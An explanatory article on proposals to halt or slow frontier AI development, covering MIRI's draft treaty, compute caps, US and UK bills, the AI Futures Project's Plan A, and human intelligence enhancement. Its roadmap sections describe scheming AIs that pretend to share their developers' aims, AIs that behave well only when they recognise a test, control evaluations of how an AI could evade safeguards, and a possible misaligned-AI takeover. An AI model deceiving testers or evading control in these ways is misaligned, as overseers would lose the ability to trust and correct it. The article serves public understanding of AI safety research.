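# What a global halt to AI development is meant to buy time for

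## What a halt would stop, and why its ending is disputed

A global halt to AI development is a proposed international agreement under which states would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, while people kept using existing systems. Its advocates fear above all that a company or government will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it. No state has adopted a halt, but researchers have drafted a treaty for one, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills against superintelligence in September 2026, and the heads of the leading AI companies now argue in public about how much they should slow down.

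People use the word "pause" for proposals that have little in common. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months to allow time to write shared safety rules. A halt has no set end date and would last until the world had met some condition, but its advocates disagree about what that condition should be.

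A controlled slowdown, by contrast, lets AI capabilities advance in steps as safety allows. Its most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wants a law that would block models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On the day Amodei published, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible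 limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Campaigners for a ban reject all this. Miotti, who leads ControlAI, a non-profit that drafts legislation on the subject, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is too strong if companies take each step of a slowdown only once it is safe, because if a step never became safe, they would never take it. The criticism is fair if they would take the next step anyway, a little later.

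A permanent ban has no condition that ends it, but many proposals called bans do. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. These conditions make the proposal a halt rather than a permanent ban.

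### The premise

Every version of the halt rests on the claim that nobody has solved alignment for very capable AI systems and that solving it may be hard. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The fullest draft of a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts from this claim. Scher and colleagues write that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and say they will not defend the point in full. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

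Their reasons are roughly these. A modern AI model gets its behaviour from an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, not from code that engineers write line by line. No one can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them by hand. Easier problems also remain unsolved. Users can still talk models into output that developers try to prevent, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. This is good evidence that present methods are unreliable on present systems, but weaker evidence about far more advanced systems, which could be harder to align or could come with better tools for aligning them.

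The argument for a halt does not need certainty here, however. Scher and colleagues say that a 10% chance of human extinction would be enough. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put at least that probability on an extremely bad outcome, given AI that outperforms humans at every task. They also quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Amodei starts from similar numbers but reaches the opposite policy, because he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small while they build. MIRI's researchers think that nobody yet knows how to do this, and that a developer who tries and fails may not get another attempt.

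### What MIRI's draft would forbid and what it would allow

MIRI's researchers published their draft in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 goes through its fifteen articles one by one. The draft's main measure is a compute cap, a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train one AI model. It sets several thresholds, measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single elementary arithmetic operation. The lower rows of the table show where some existing models fall on the same scale.

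| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft, or model for comparison |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval, no monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report to a technical body, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring during the run |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a finished model | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| About 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
| About 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B |
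| Above 10²⁵ | About 30 models by 2025, GPT-4 the first of them |

The cap therefore sits below models that already existed when MIRI proposed it. Companies could keep running those models but could not train similar ones from scratch. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and a cap that is too high could be fatal, while one that is too low would only be expensive.

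AI models would still gradually improve under a cap on computing power alone, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computing power to reach a given ability. This is called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power required falls by a factor of three each year. A single invention can bring a larger saving. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

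For that reason the draft also restricts research, which its writers concede is normally a bad idea. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for spreading a training run over scattered machines, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body set up under the agreement could put a topic under review or prohibit it. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because few people can do such work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to monitor these researchers.

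Chips are the part of the scheme that inspectors can count. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility (the H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Larger clusters would move to monitored sites, where inspectors would check that the chips run existing models and do not train forbidden ones. The chips would not be destroyed, and factories could make more under supervision.

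This last choice affects how a halt ends. If unused chips, methods or knowledge pile up during a halt, AI could advance suddenly once the limits are lifted or someone breaks them. Such a stockpile is usually called an overhang. Scher and colleagues knowingly accept part of this risk. A country that left their agreement might move fast with the chips it had, whereas rebuilding the industry after the world had dismantled it might take a decade or more. They keep the chips so that people don't lose the AI they use now, and they rely on verification and political will to stop a breakout. The research restrictions work against the other part of an overhang, the accumulation of better methods.

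The halt would stop advances in AI's general ability. The draft explicitly allows self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, industrial automation and scientific uses, along with small-scale training and the everyday use of existing chatbots.

The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would form an executive council that decides by unanimity. It starts with these two because of how soon others could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might give a couple of years before the next contender did. Amodei's estimate of the American lead in late 2026 is similar, with American companies rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The draft therefore aims for nearly universal membership,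 with sanctions for holdouts and, as a last resort, targeted attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

Its writers put the length of the halt at "potentially decades". They think a five-year halt might cut the risk substantially or might not be enough, and they would rather have a long agreement that can end early than a short one that may need extending. The articles on review and withdrawal are there to let it end early.

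### Bills, letters and refusals

The draft acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist. That was still true at the end of 2026, but legislators had taken up parts of the idea. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington. Sanders launched it with the phrase "slow it down", which Fortune used in the headline of *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but the bill goes well beyond a slowdown, combining a temporary pause with a permanent ban. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version would cover systems that take at least 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times MIRI's cap. Companies could not train or modify these systems, or release any still unreleased. The pause would end when a new Department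 of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A government could meet both conditions without anyone having learned anything new about alignment.

The ban on superintelligence itself would have no end date, and its scope would depend on the definition. The bill counts an AI as superintelligent if it surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or if it could act to destroy or disempower humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* noted that a regulator would have to decide when improvement across many abilities had gone too far. The British bill, which Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September from a draft by ControlAI, does not compare AI with human minds. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill's test is whether a system could seriously damage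 national security through its capacity to displace or subvert the human authorities. Under either test, officials would have to judge an ability, ideally before the system that has it exists. Counting operations, as MIRI's cap requires, is cruder but much easier to check.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Both versions of the American one are in committee, and Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January. On 2 December he declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, but *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that only the president can do this. Congress will be friendlier to him in January, because the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear what the new majority will do about AI, and even a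 united party would fall short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. President Trump's administration favours fewer rules, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

More than 70 UK MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

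Beijing has been no keener on a slowdown. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed his warnings as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). His essay had also urged Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, so the ministry was responding to more than the question of pace. In early December, several senior Chinese AI figures rejected a slowdown on its merits at a forum in Hong Kong. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI* reported that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". But he allowed for restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. He speaks as an adviser, and his exception is narrow, but it covers some of what advocates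 of a halt fear most.

The United States and China have a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, both announced after the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. MIRI's researchers imagined something like this as an early step toward their agreement, with limits on training to follow. The American aims are more modest. Before the November talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

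### One means, several ends

If the politics changed and the two governments signed, they would still have to decide what they were waiting for, and advocates of a halt give different answers. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limits might be lifted once alignment research has a years-long record of solving its problems, experts agree that the methods work, controls on misuse are in place, and AI development is confined to a single, globally monitored project. Others would use the time to raise human intelligence, so that more capable people can work on the problem, or to develop a kind of AI that does not pursue goals. Some want the halt to be permanent.

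These purposes need very different amounts of time. Staffing a government department might take a year or two. A research field needs longer to earn the kind of trust that MIRI's researchers ask for, and nobody can say how much longer because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A plan that depends on genetically enhanced children cannot finish before those children have grown up, and a permanent ban has to outlast every government that signs it. A halt long enough for one purpose may be too short to help with another, and no treaty may last long enough for all of them.

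## Time for alignment research while AI advances slowly

A full halt would give alignment researchers more time, but they could study only the systems that already exist. Some researchers think this would waste much of that time. The failures they fear most, such as an AI hiding its aims from its testers, may show up clearly only in more capable systems, and nobody can be sure that a remedy works on such a system before trying it on one. More capable AI could also do much of the research. These researchers would let AI improve in steps, waiting before each step until they had learned enough to take it.

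The fullest plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues there had earlier written "AI 2027", a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, a course that avoids both outcomes, called Plan A. The group recommends Plan A but doesn't predict that it will happen. They expect superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive, and in the new scenario the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040.

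Plan A slows AI development rather than halting it. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, fast enough that the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by then, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### A deal that both sides could check

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its logic in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The scenario assumes that the United States has a wise government, while every other government acts in its own interest and cheats when it would benefit. It can therefore help a reader judge whether the arrangement would work if the US government wanted it, but it isn't evidence that the US government will want it.

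In the story, several alarming advances convince American leaders that they have lost control of events, but they can't slow down alone because China would carry on. China accepts a joint deal because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie improves its position. One reader objected that a deal could hurt China's leaders even if it helped the country, since it would make ordinary citizens much richer and weaken the elite's hold over them. Another answered that losing the race to the United States would threaten the leaders more. Both points are guesses, since outsiders know little about China's leadership.

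Since neither government trusts the other, the terms have to hold even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The governments could send new chips only to licensed buyers and post inspectors in the factories. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. Kokotajlo's team estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites where the other side could monitor their use. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

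Each side would also place data centres where the other could destroy them. If one government broke the deal, the other could bomb its chips, so neither would gain much by racing ahead. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It explains why the world keeps building enormous numbers of chips under Plan A. Bombing can destroy chips but can't make researchers forget a method, so the team wants AI to improve mainly because companies train it with more computing power, and wants algorithmic progress to slow down.

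Friedman criticises this part of the plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The scenario puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and he objects that it treats both countries as merely convenient locations. He also doubts that vulnerability brings stability. A nuclear power can absorb an attack and retaliate with its surviving weapons, but the owner of an exposed data centre has a reason to act before losing it, perhaps on a false alarm. This worry grows later in the scenario, because by the mid-2030s much of the Chinese and American economies would depend on those sites.

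The deal would also require companies to publish their research, though not their model weights. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, this openness is central to the plan because the governments would use the published research to decide what to regulate. Outside scientists could check the companies' safety claims. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods, since they couldn't keep the advantage of a method they had to publish.

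That last effect may be weak, because many researchers like to publish and might work harder if allowed to. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, team member Romeo Dean found this argument compelling when a podcast host put it to him, and conceded that regulation would have to account for most of the slowdown. Another commenter doubted that regulators could manage this. He imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to work out whether a half-published Indian training method had made models more dangerous while also handling complaints about bias and a data centre harming fish. He guessed that such agencies could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress.

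Some advocates of a halt would rather keep AI research secret, so that a dangerous discovery could not spread. Kokotajlo replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' arguments for safety. He would consider stricter limits if governments were willing to impose them and found a way to reduce this harm.

Plan A would let several companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training models under a shared ceiling on capability. Both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. People everywhere could use the resulting AIs. Other countries would join with less of a say, in return for data centres, access and a share of the wealth. MIRI's researchers would instead confine any later development to one monitored project. Kokotajlo's team wants several comparable AIs partly because they can monitor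 one another, and partly because a single dominant project could give its owners control of everything else.

### From a shutdown to a handover

The scenario begins with a short, complete shutdown of AI development while the two governments set up their controls, which are ready in 2030. The ceiling then rises through the early 2030s. To go further, a company has to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

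In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit on AI ability, at about the level of the best human experts. Until about 2040, the companies put millions or billions of these AIs to work, many of them on alignment. Because the AIs may not be trustworthy, safety depends on what researchers call control, which means arranging things so that an AI could not do serious damage even if it tried. The AIs work inside closed and guarded data centres, AIs from other companies monitor them, and people examine anything suspicious. Developers also keep the AIs' written reasoning readable to people, which is practical once nobody is racing.

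People would first use this labour to find out how far they can trust the AIs, then give them harder alignment problems as trust grew. Astral Codex Ten puts the total at tens of billions of researcher-years. The best result would be a new AI design whose properties researchers could prove mathematically. Meanwhile, governments and citizens would have to decide what values the AIs should hold and whose instructions they should follow, since engineering can't settle those questions.

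Around 2040 in the story, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human governments still make ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse a leader who tried to stage a coup or launch missiles for no reason. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander treats the date as a narrative convenience. If the trusted AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that time.

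### The alignment roadmap

The alignment roadmap, a supplement to the scenario, covers the research in more detail. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, developed it with Thomas Larsen, and they call it a very rough draft. They wrote it for a harsher case than Plan A. In that case, one responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and must do all the work in that time. The stages would be much the same under a treaty, but researchers would have years instead of months.

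The preparation stage has already begun and lasts until AI makes AI researchers about three times as productive, or can do nearly all the work of a fairly senior research engineer. Until then, AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe by themselves or to transform safety research. Researchers use the time to develop safeguards and build the tests they will need later.

**Mitigation and useful work.** AIs now become capable enough that scheming is a serious concern. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. Such AIs would also be very useful, so the company keeps increasing their ability while it relies on three kinds of experiment:

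- In a control evaluation, researchers estimate what an AI could do if it tried to get around the safeguards, and improve the safeguards until it would fail. This doesn't require them to know what the AI wants.
- In work on misalignment analogies, researchers deliberately produce AIs that scheme or behave as a schemer might, and try out ways to detect and correct them. The results may not carry over to an AI that came to scheme by itself.
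- In behavioural tests, researchers check whether an AI does difficult work honestly and well. They keep some types of task out of its training, to see whether good behaviour extends to tasks it has never met.

Researchers can't trust the results of behavioural tests until they have ruled out scheming, because a scheming AI would behave well whenever it recognised a test. If they succeed, the remaining problem looks more like the ordinary one of training a model to do a job properly.

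Greenblatt guesses that safety research would go only about three times as fast in the period when AI makes the people who build AI between three and fifteen times as productive. Much of safety research has no quick test of whether an AI got the right answer.

The company pauses increases in its AIs' general ability once they could take over both AI research and safety research, provided that people could trust them to. Stopping earlier would leave it with less capable help, while going further would risk reaching a level where its safeguards might no longer work. It uses most of its lead during the pause trying to establish that the AIs are not scheming, do good work even on questions people can't easily check, follow instructions and accept correction. A longer pause gives it more time to learn this but makes it more likely that a less careful rival will overtake it.

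The company then openly decides to hand over to the AIs nearly all the work of building their successors. Otherwise it would slide into depending on them as events became too fast for people to follow. The AIs must be good enough that each generation makes the next one more trustworthy, but they don't have to be perfect. They also have to deal with rival companies by sharing a cheap alignment method, staying ahead, getting regulation passed or sabotaging the competition.

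The fallbacks depend on what goes wrong. If the safeguards stop working early, the company can pause at a lower level of AI ability, though Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some added risk beforehand to save time for the pause. If the company catches an AI scheming, it should reconsider how it uses that AI, tell the public and use the evidence to press governments for Plan A. If alignment looks too hard for the time left, the company could use its AIs to work on copying human minds into computers. It could also stop, let others overtake it and give them its safety methods, though Greenblatt and Larsen think no chief executive is likely to do this. With so short a lead, they think the most likely outcome may be a takeover by misaligned AIs.

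A treaty would improve the fallbacks more than the research methods. One reader did not believe that people would still have a choice about handing over power after ten years alongside millions of human-level AIs. The AI Futures Project replied that if alignment took longer than the scenario allows, governments would keep the limit on AI capabilities in place for more years. If people could not control AIs at the level of top experts, governments would have to set the limit lower, at a level where control still worked. A company with a few months' lead can do very little of either.

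### Ten years, three years or a few months

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already ranked such plans by how much political will they need and how much time they provide. *AI 2040* uses the same letters.

| Plan | Who slows down, or wins the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
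| B | The US government, which secures a lead over rivals | 1 to 3 years |
| C | One leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside a company does what it can | Little or none |

In *AI 2040*, Plan B includes sabotaging other countries' projects, which can make Plan A harder to reach. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that Plan A is unlikely but that something like it is worth pushing for, because even a partial version would help. A treaty with good monitoring and open research but a poorly chosen ceiling could still give people time to choose a better ceiling.

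Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues for much less, an extra year or two, which falls within Greenblatt's Plan B. According to the roadmap, that would allow a much more thorough pause than a company could manage alone. But by Amodei's own estimate, the American lead over China is usually shorter than that, so the United States can't take the extra time without a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown. The chip restrictions he favours could lengthen the lead, but they would make it harder to get China to slow down.

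### Whether useful AI researchers are already dangerous

Halt advocates object that all of these plans need an AI that is capable enough to help solve alignment but still safe to use, and that such an AI may never exist. The hard part of the research is finding new ideas, which people can't easily check. An AI that could do this could probably also work out what its overseers want to hear and how to get around them. If people had good reason to trust it, they would already have solved much of the problem they wanted its help with.

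Greenblatt and Larsen argue that people can get useful work out of AIs they don't trust. They expect, though they are uncertain, that control of such AIs will keep working somewhat beyond the point where AIs could do the research in place of people. The AIs wouldn't have to be cleverer than the best human scientists, because there would be so many of them working so quickly. It is an open question whether numbers and speed can make up for a missing insight. A treaty at least lets governments approach the dangerous level of ability slowly, and stop if their safeguards begin to fail.

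Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi, thinks people who do alignment research with AIs will probably settle on false conclusions. He thinks sound research would most likely show that they shouldn't build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he doubts that people who had come so far would accept this. His objection applies even if the safeguards hold, because an AI that never leaves its data centre can still cause a disaster if its overseers accept a flawed proof of safety.

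The roadmap partly supports him. Greenblatt and Larsen note that AIs are good at producing philosophy that looks valid but isn't, and that current models are better at AI research than at safety research. They would train AIs on hard problems whose answers people can check afterwards, such as rediscovering unpublished results or designing a rocket without test flights. They hope the skill carries over to alignment, though nobody has shown that it would. Plan A offers outside checks that a lone company lacks, since rival AIs and independent scientists could all examine the same published argument. Those checks are weaker if the AIs learned in similar ways and make similar mistakes.

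Even so, Soares calls the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and thinks attempting it might turn up evidence frightening enough to make world leaders switch to a full halt.

### Why they prefer a slowdown to a full stop

Kokotajlo's team includes a full stop in the scenario as Plan S, for "shutdown". They call it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A, but they don't recommend it, mainly because they expect any such agreement to break down eventually. If the world had only waited during the halt, it would then be back in the race. Astral Codex Ten cites the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia and the United States let expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. On this view, people should decide what they want from an agreement and get it within a decade or two.

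A long halt also gives cheaters more time to develop AI in secret. Assuming that China hides 1.5% of its chips from inspectors, the team calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. They estimate that it would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Meanwhile, better chips and methods would let smaller and smaller groups carry out dangerous training runs, until inspectors could no longer find them all. Alexander adds that aligned AI could reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which he thinks is another reason to delay for decades at most.

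Plan A would also give voters a reason to keep the deal by paying every American a rapidly growing dividend out of the wealth that AI creates, whereas a full stop would offer them safety and the AI they already have. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the team believes people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but doesn't believe they can prevent it altogether.

The weak point in this reasoning is what would happen if the deal broke down. If Plan A failed in 2036, both countries would have AIs as capable as the best human experts and far more chips than today, and superintelligence might be very close. The two countries' safety would depend on each government actually destroying the other's data centres. If a full stop failed in the same year, AI would be far less advanced. Plan A is a better bet than a full stop if alignment research makes real progress before the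 deal fails, and a worse one otherwise.

One reader proposed going further than MIRI's draft by dismantling the chip industry, which he thought would leave 10 to 20 years to negotiate another agreement if the first one failed. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would bring a large advantage in a world with almost no monitored chips, and little in a world full of them. The reader answered that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would be unlikely to run a project on hidden chips and very likely to bomb one.

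Readers who wanted the longer stop also thought Kokotajlo's team had overlooked the best use for it. These readers would use several decades to try to make people more intelligent before anyone attempted to build superintelligence again. Kokotajlo was sceptical. He noted that many of the people now racing to build it are already very clever, and that more intelligent people might build it faster.

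## Time to make humans smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares have made the best-known case for using a halt to raise human intelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a shutdown of frontier AI development. In one of its online supplements, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say they think alignment has a solution, but that today's researchers are not smart enough for their confidence in a proposed solution to be good evidence that it works.

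Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to alchemy. An alchemist who felt close to turning lead into gold could in principle have told that feeling apart from knowing how, but alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Scientists still hold on to favourite theories until experiments have refuted them several times. This usually does little harm, because the next experiment corrects the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a next experiment with superintelligence, because a misaligned one would kill the people who might have learned from it. Kokotajlo's team hopes to avoid this by raising AI's ability in small steps and learning from each one. People who think that will work have much less reason to want smarter humans.

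Some people have managed with very little feedback. Einstein worked out general relativity decades before anyone could put a clock on a satellite and watch it run at a different rate. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might reach a point where the plans they expected to work did work. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they say, for example, that such people would never predict that an engineering project would finish on time and within budget unless it was going to. This is a guess, since nobody has met such people. Einstein is also mixed evidence for it, since he spent his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that failed.

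The other half of the argument concerns motives. Enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else, and other people would have some chance of telling the kind ones from the sociopaths. They would have to be clever enough to design a superintelligence deliberately instead of growing one through training, but they wouldn't have to be superintelligent themselves. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a call by Yudkowsky and Soares for collaborators in biotechnology, adds that smarter people might help even if they never solved alignment, by writing better treaties or by speeding up medicine and science so much that superintelligence no longer seemed worth the risk.

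The two writers call enhancement very uncertain and say they aren't experts in the biology, but they consider it the most promising of several paths they want humanity to explore. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers no, and compares the attempt to racing cyborg horses built with 1908 technology against the Model T. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment, so the AI companies would have to stop first. People who dislike the idea of enhancement can therefore support starting a halt now and argue about the rest later. The argument about enhancement is harder to postpone when deciding how long the halt should last, because a halt meant for enhancement may have to run for more than a generation.

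### How much smarter

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now promotes work on enhancement, writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) that humanity needs many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability. IQ tests put the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so this is equivalent to an IQ of about 205, which would occur by chance once in a trillion births. No test can measure anyone at that level, and Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect stand-in for the ability to solve problems. He doesn't aim higher because each further step away from ordinary humans would add risk.

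Algernon's law is a general reason to doubt that gains like this are available. If a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without a drawback, natural selection would probably have spread it already. Any remaining change should have a drawback or lie beyond evolution's reach. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of the drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy would have endangered a hungry ancestor, but it does little harm where food is plentiful. Modern people can also select for a trait much more strongly than nature did, and they can use wires and electric power, which evolution could not.

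### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy one form of enhancement, embryo selection. An IVF clinic usually creates several embryos, and a company can read the DNA of each one and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Doctors then implant the embryo with the best score. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points, with wide uncertainty for any one child. That figure assumed about five usable embryos, and ten would have raised it to about 3 points, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The study also tested height predictions in 28 real families. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why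 screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

Companies now claim larger gains. In September 2026, for example, the American start-up Nucleus Genomics advertised a gain of 14 IQ points from choosing embryos with its newest model. That is the expected difference between the best and worst of ten embryos, but parents don't choose between only those two. According to the company's own document, the best embryo is expected to score about 7 points above the average with ten embryos and 5 with five.

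The arithmetic behind such figures is short. Siblings vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people do, which gives

gain in IQ points ≈ *k* × 15 × √(*R*² / 2)

Here *k* is how far the best embryo in a batch is expected to be above the batch's average, about 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. *R*² is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score accounts for. Nucleus claims 19%, which gives about 7 points with ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a critic of the industry in The Infinitesimal, simulated the same choice with 14%, which the critic took to be the most that any such score could achieve among siblings, and got 6 points. Part of the difference is that Nucleus corrects for noise in the short reasoning test it used. The two sides' estimates are closer than their tone suggests.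 A gain of 6 points is less than the typical difference between one person's scores on two tests taken a month apart.

Nobody has checked these predictions against children whose parents chose them this way. The oldest publicly known of those children are just over five, and there were only hundreds worldwide in 2025, according to City News Service's *Super babies?* A 2025 review, *Foretelling the Future*, points out that most of the evidence comes from modelling. A week before the Nucleus launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

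Even if the company is right, embryo selection won't produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Testing more embryos helps very little, since doubling the gain from ten would take about a thousand. If every newborn gained 7 points, the number of people above IQ 145 would roughly quadruple, assuming scores follow a bell curve. But few parents will pay $50,000 to $200,000 for a full IVF cycle with sequencing to get that gain, and hardly any of the children would be smarter than the smartest people alive today.

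### Editing genomes and selecting cells

Larger gains would require editing the genome or repeating the selection many times. Editing an embryo for intelligence means changing a great many places in its genome, because each variant has so little effect. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight thinks such editing "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. His company sells the alternative, screening embryos for IQ and other traits (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*), but editing does face real obstacles. Editing tools can damage DNA, and the damage adds up with each change. An edit may also reach only some of an embryo's cells. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by editing stem cells in a dish, a few changes at a time, and keeping only the undamaged cells.

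Repeated selection would require no gene editing. Researchers would start with stem cells and make them go through meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a parent's chromosomes to produce eggs and sperm. They would read the DNA of the resulting cells, combine the best ones into new stem cells and start again. Each round is like a human generation, but without the years it takes a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen estimates that, if the technique existed, it could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for roughly $100,000.

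He converts this into IQ using the score's correlation with IQ. A score that accounts for one ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of one third with it, so ten standard deviations on the score should raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The calculation extends a relationship that researchers measured among ordinary people far beyond anyone they have measured. It is also probably too generous for the score he used, since The Infinitesimal's critic notes that such scores partly pick up family circumstances, which embryos don't inherit through their genes. A gain of 50 points would take a child of average parents to about 150, so reaching his target of 205 would need a much better score, stronger selection or very clever parents.

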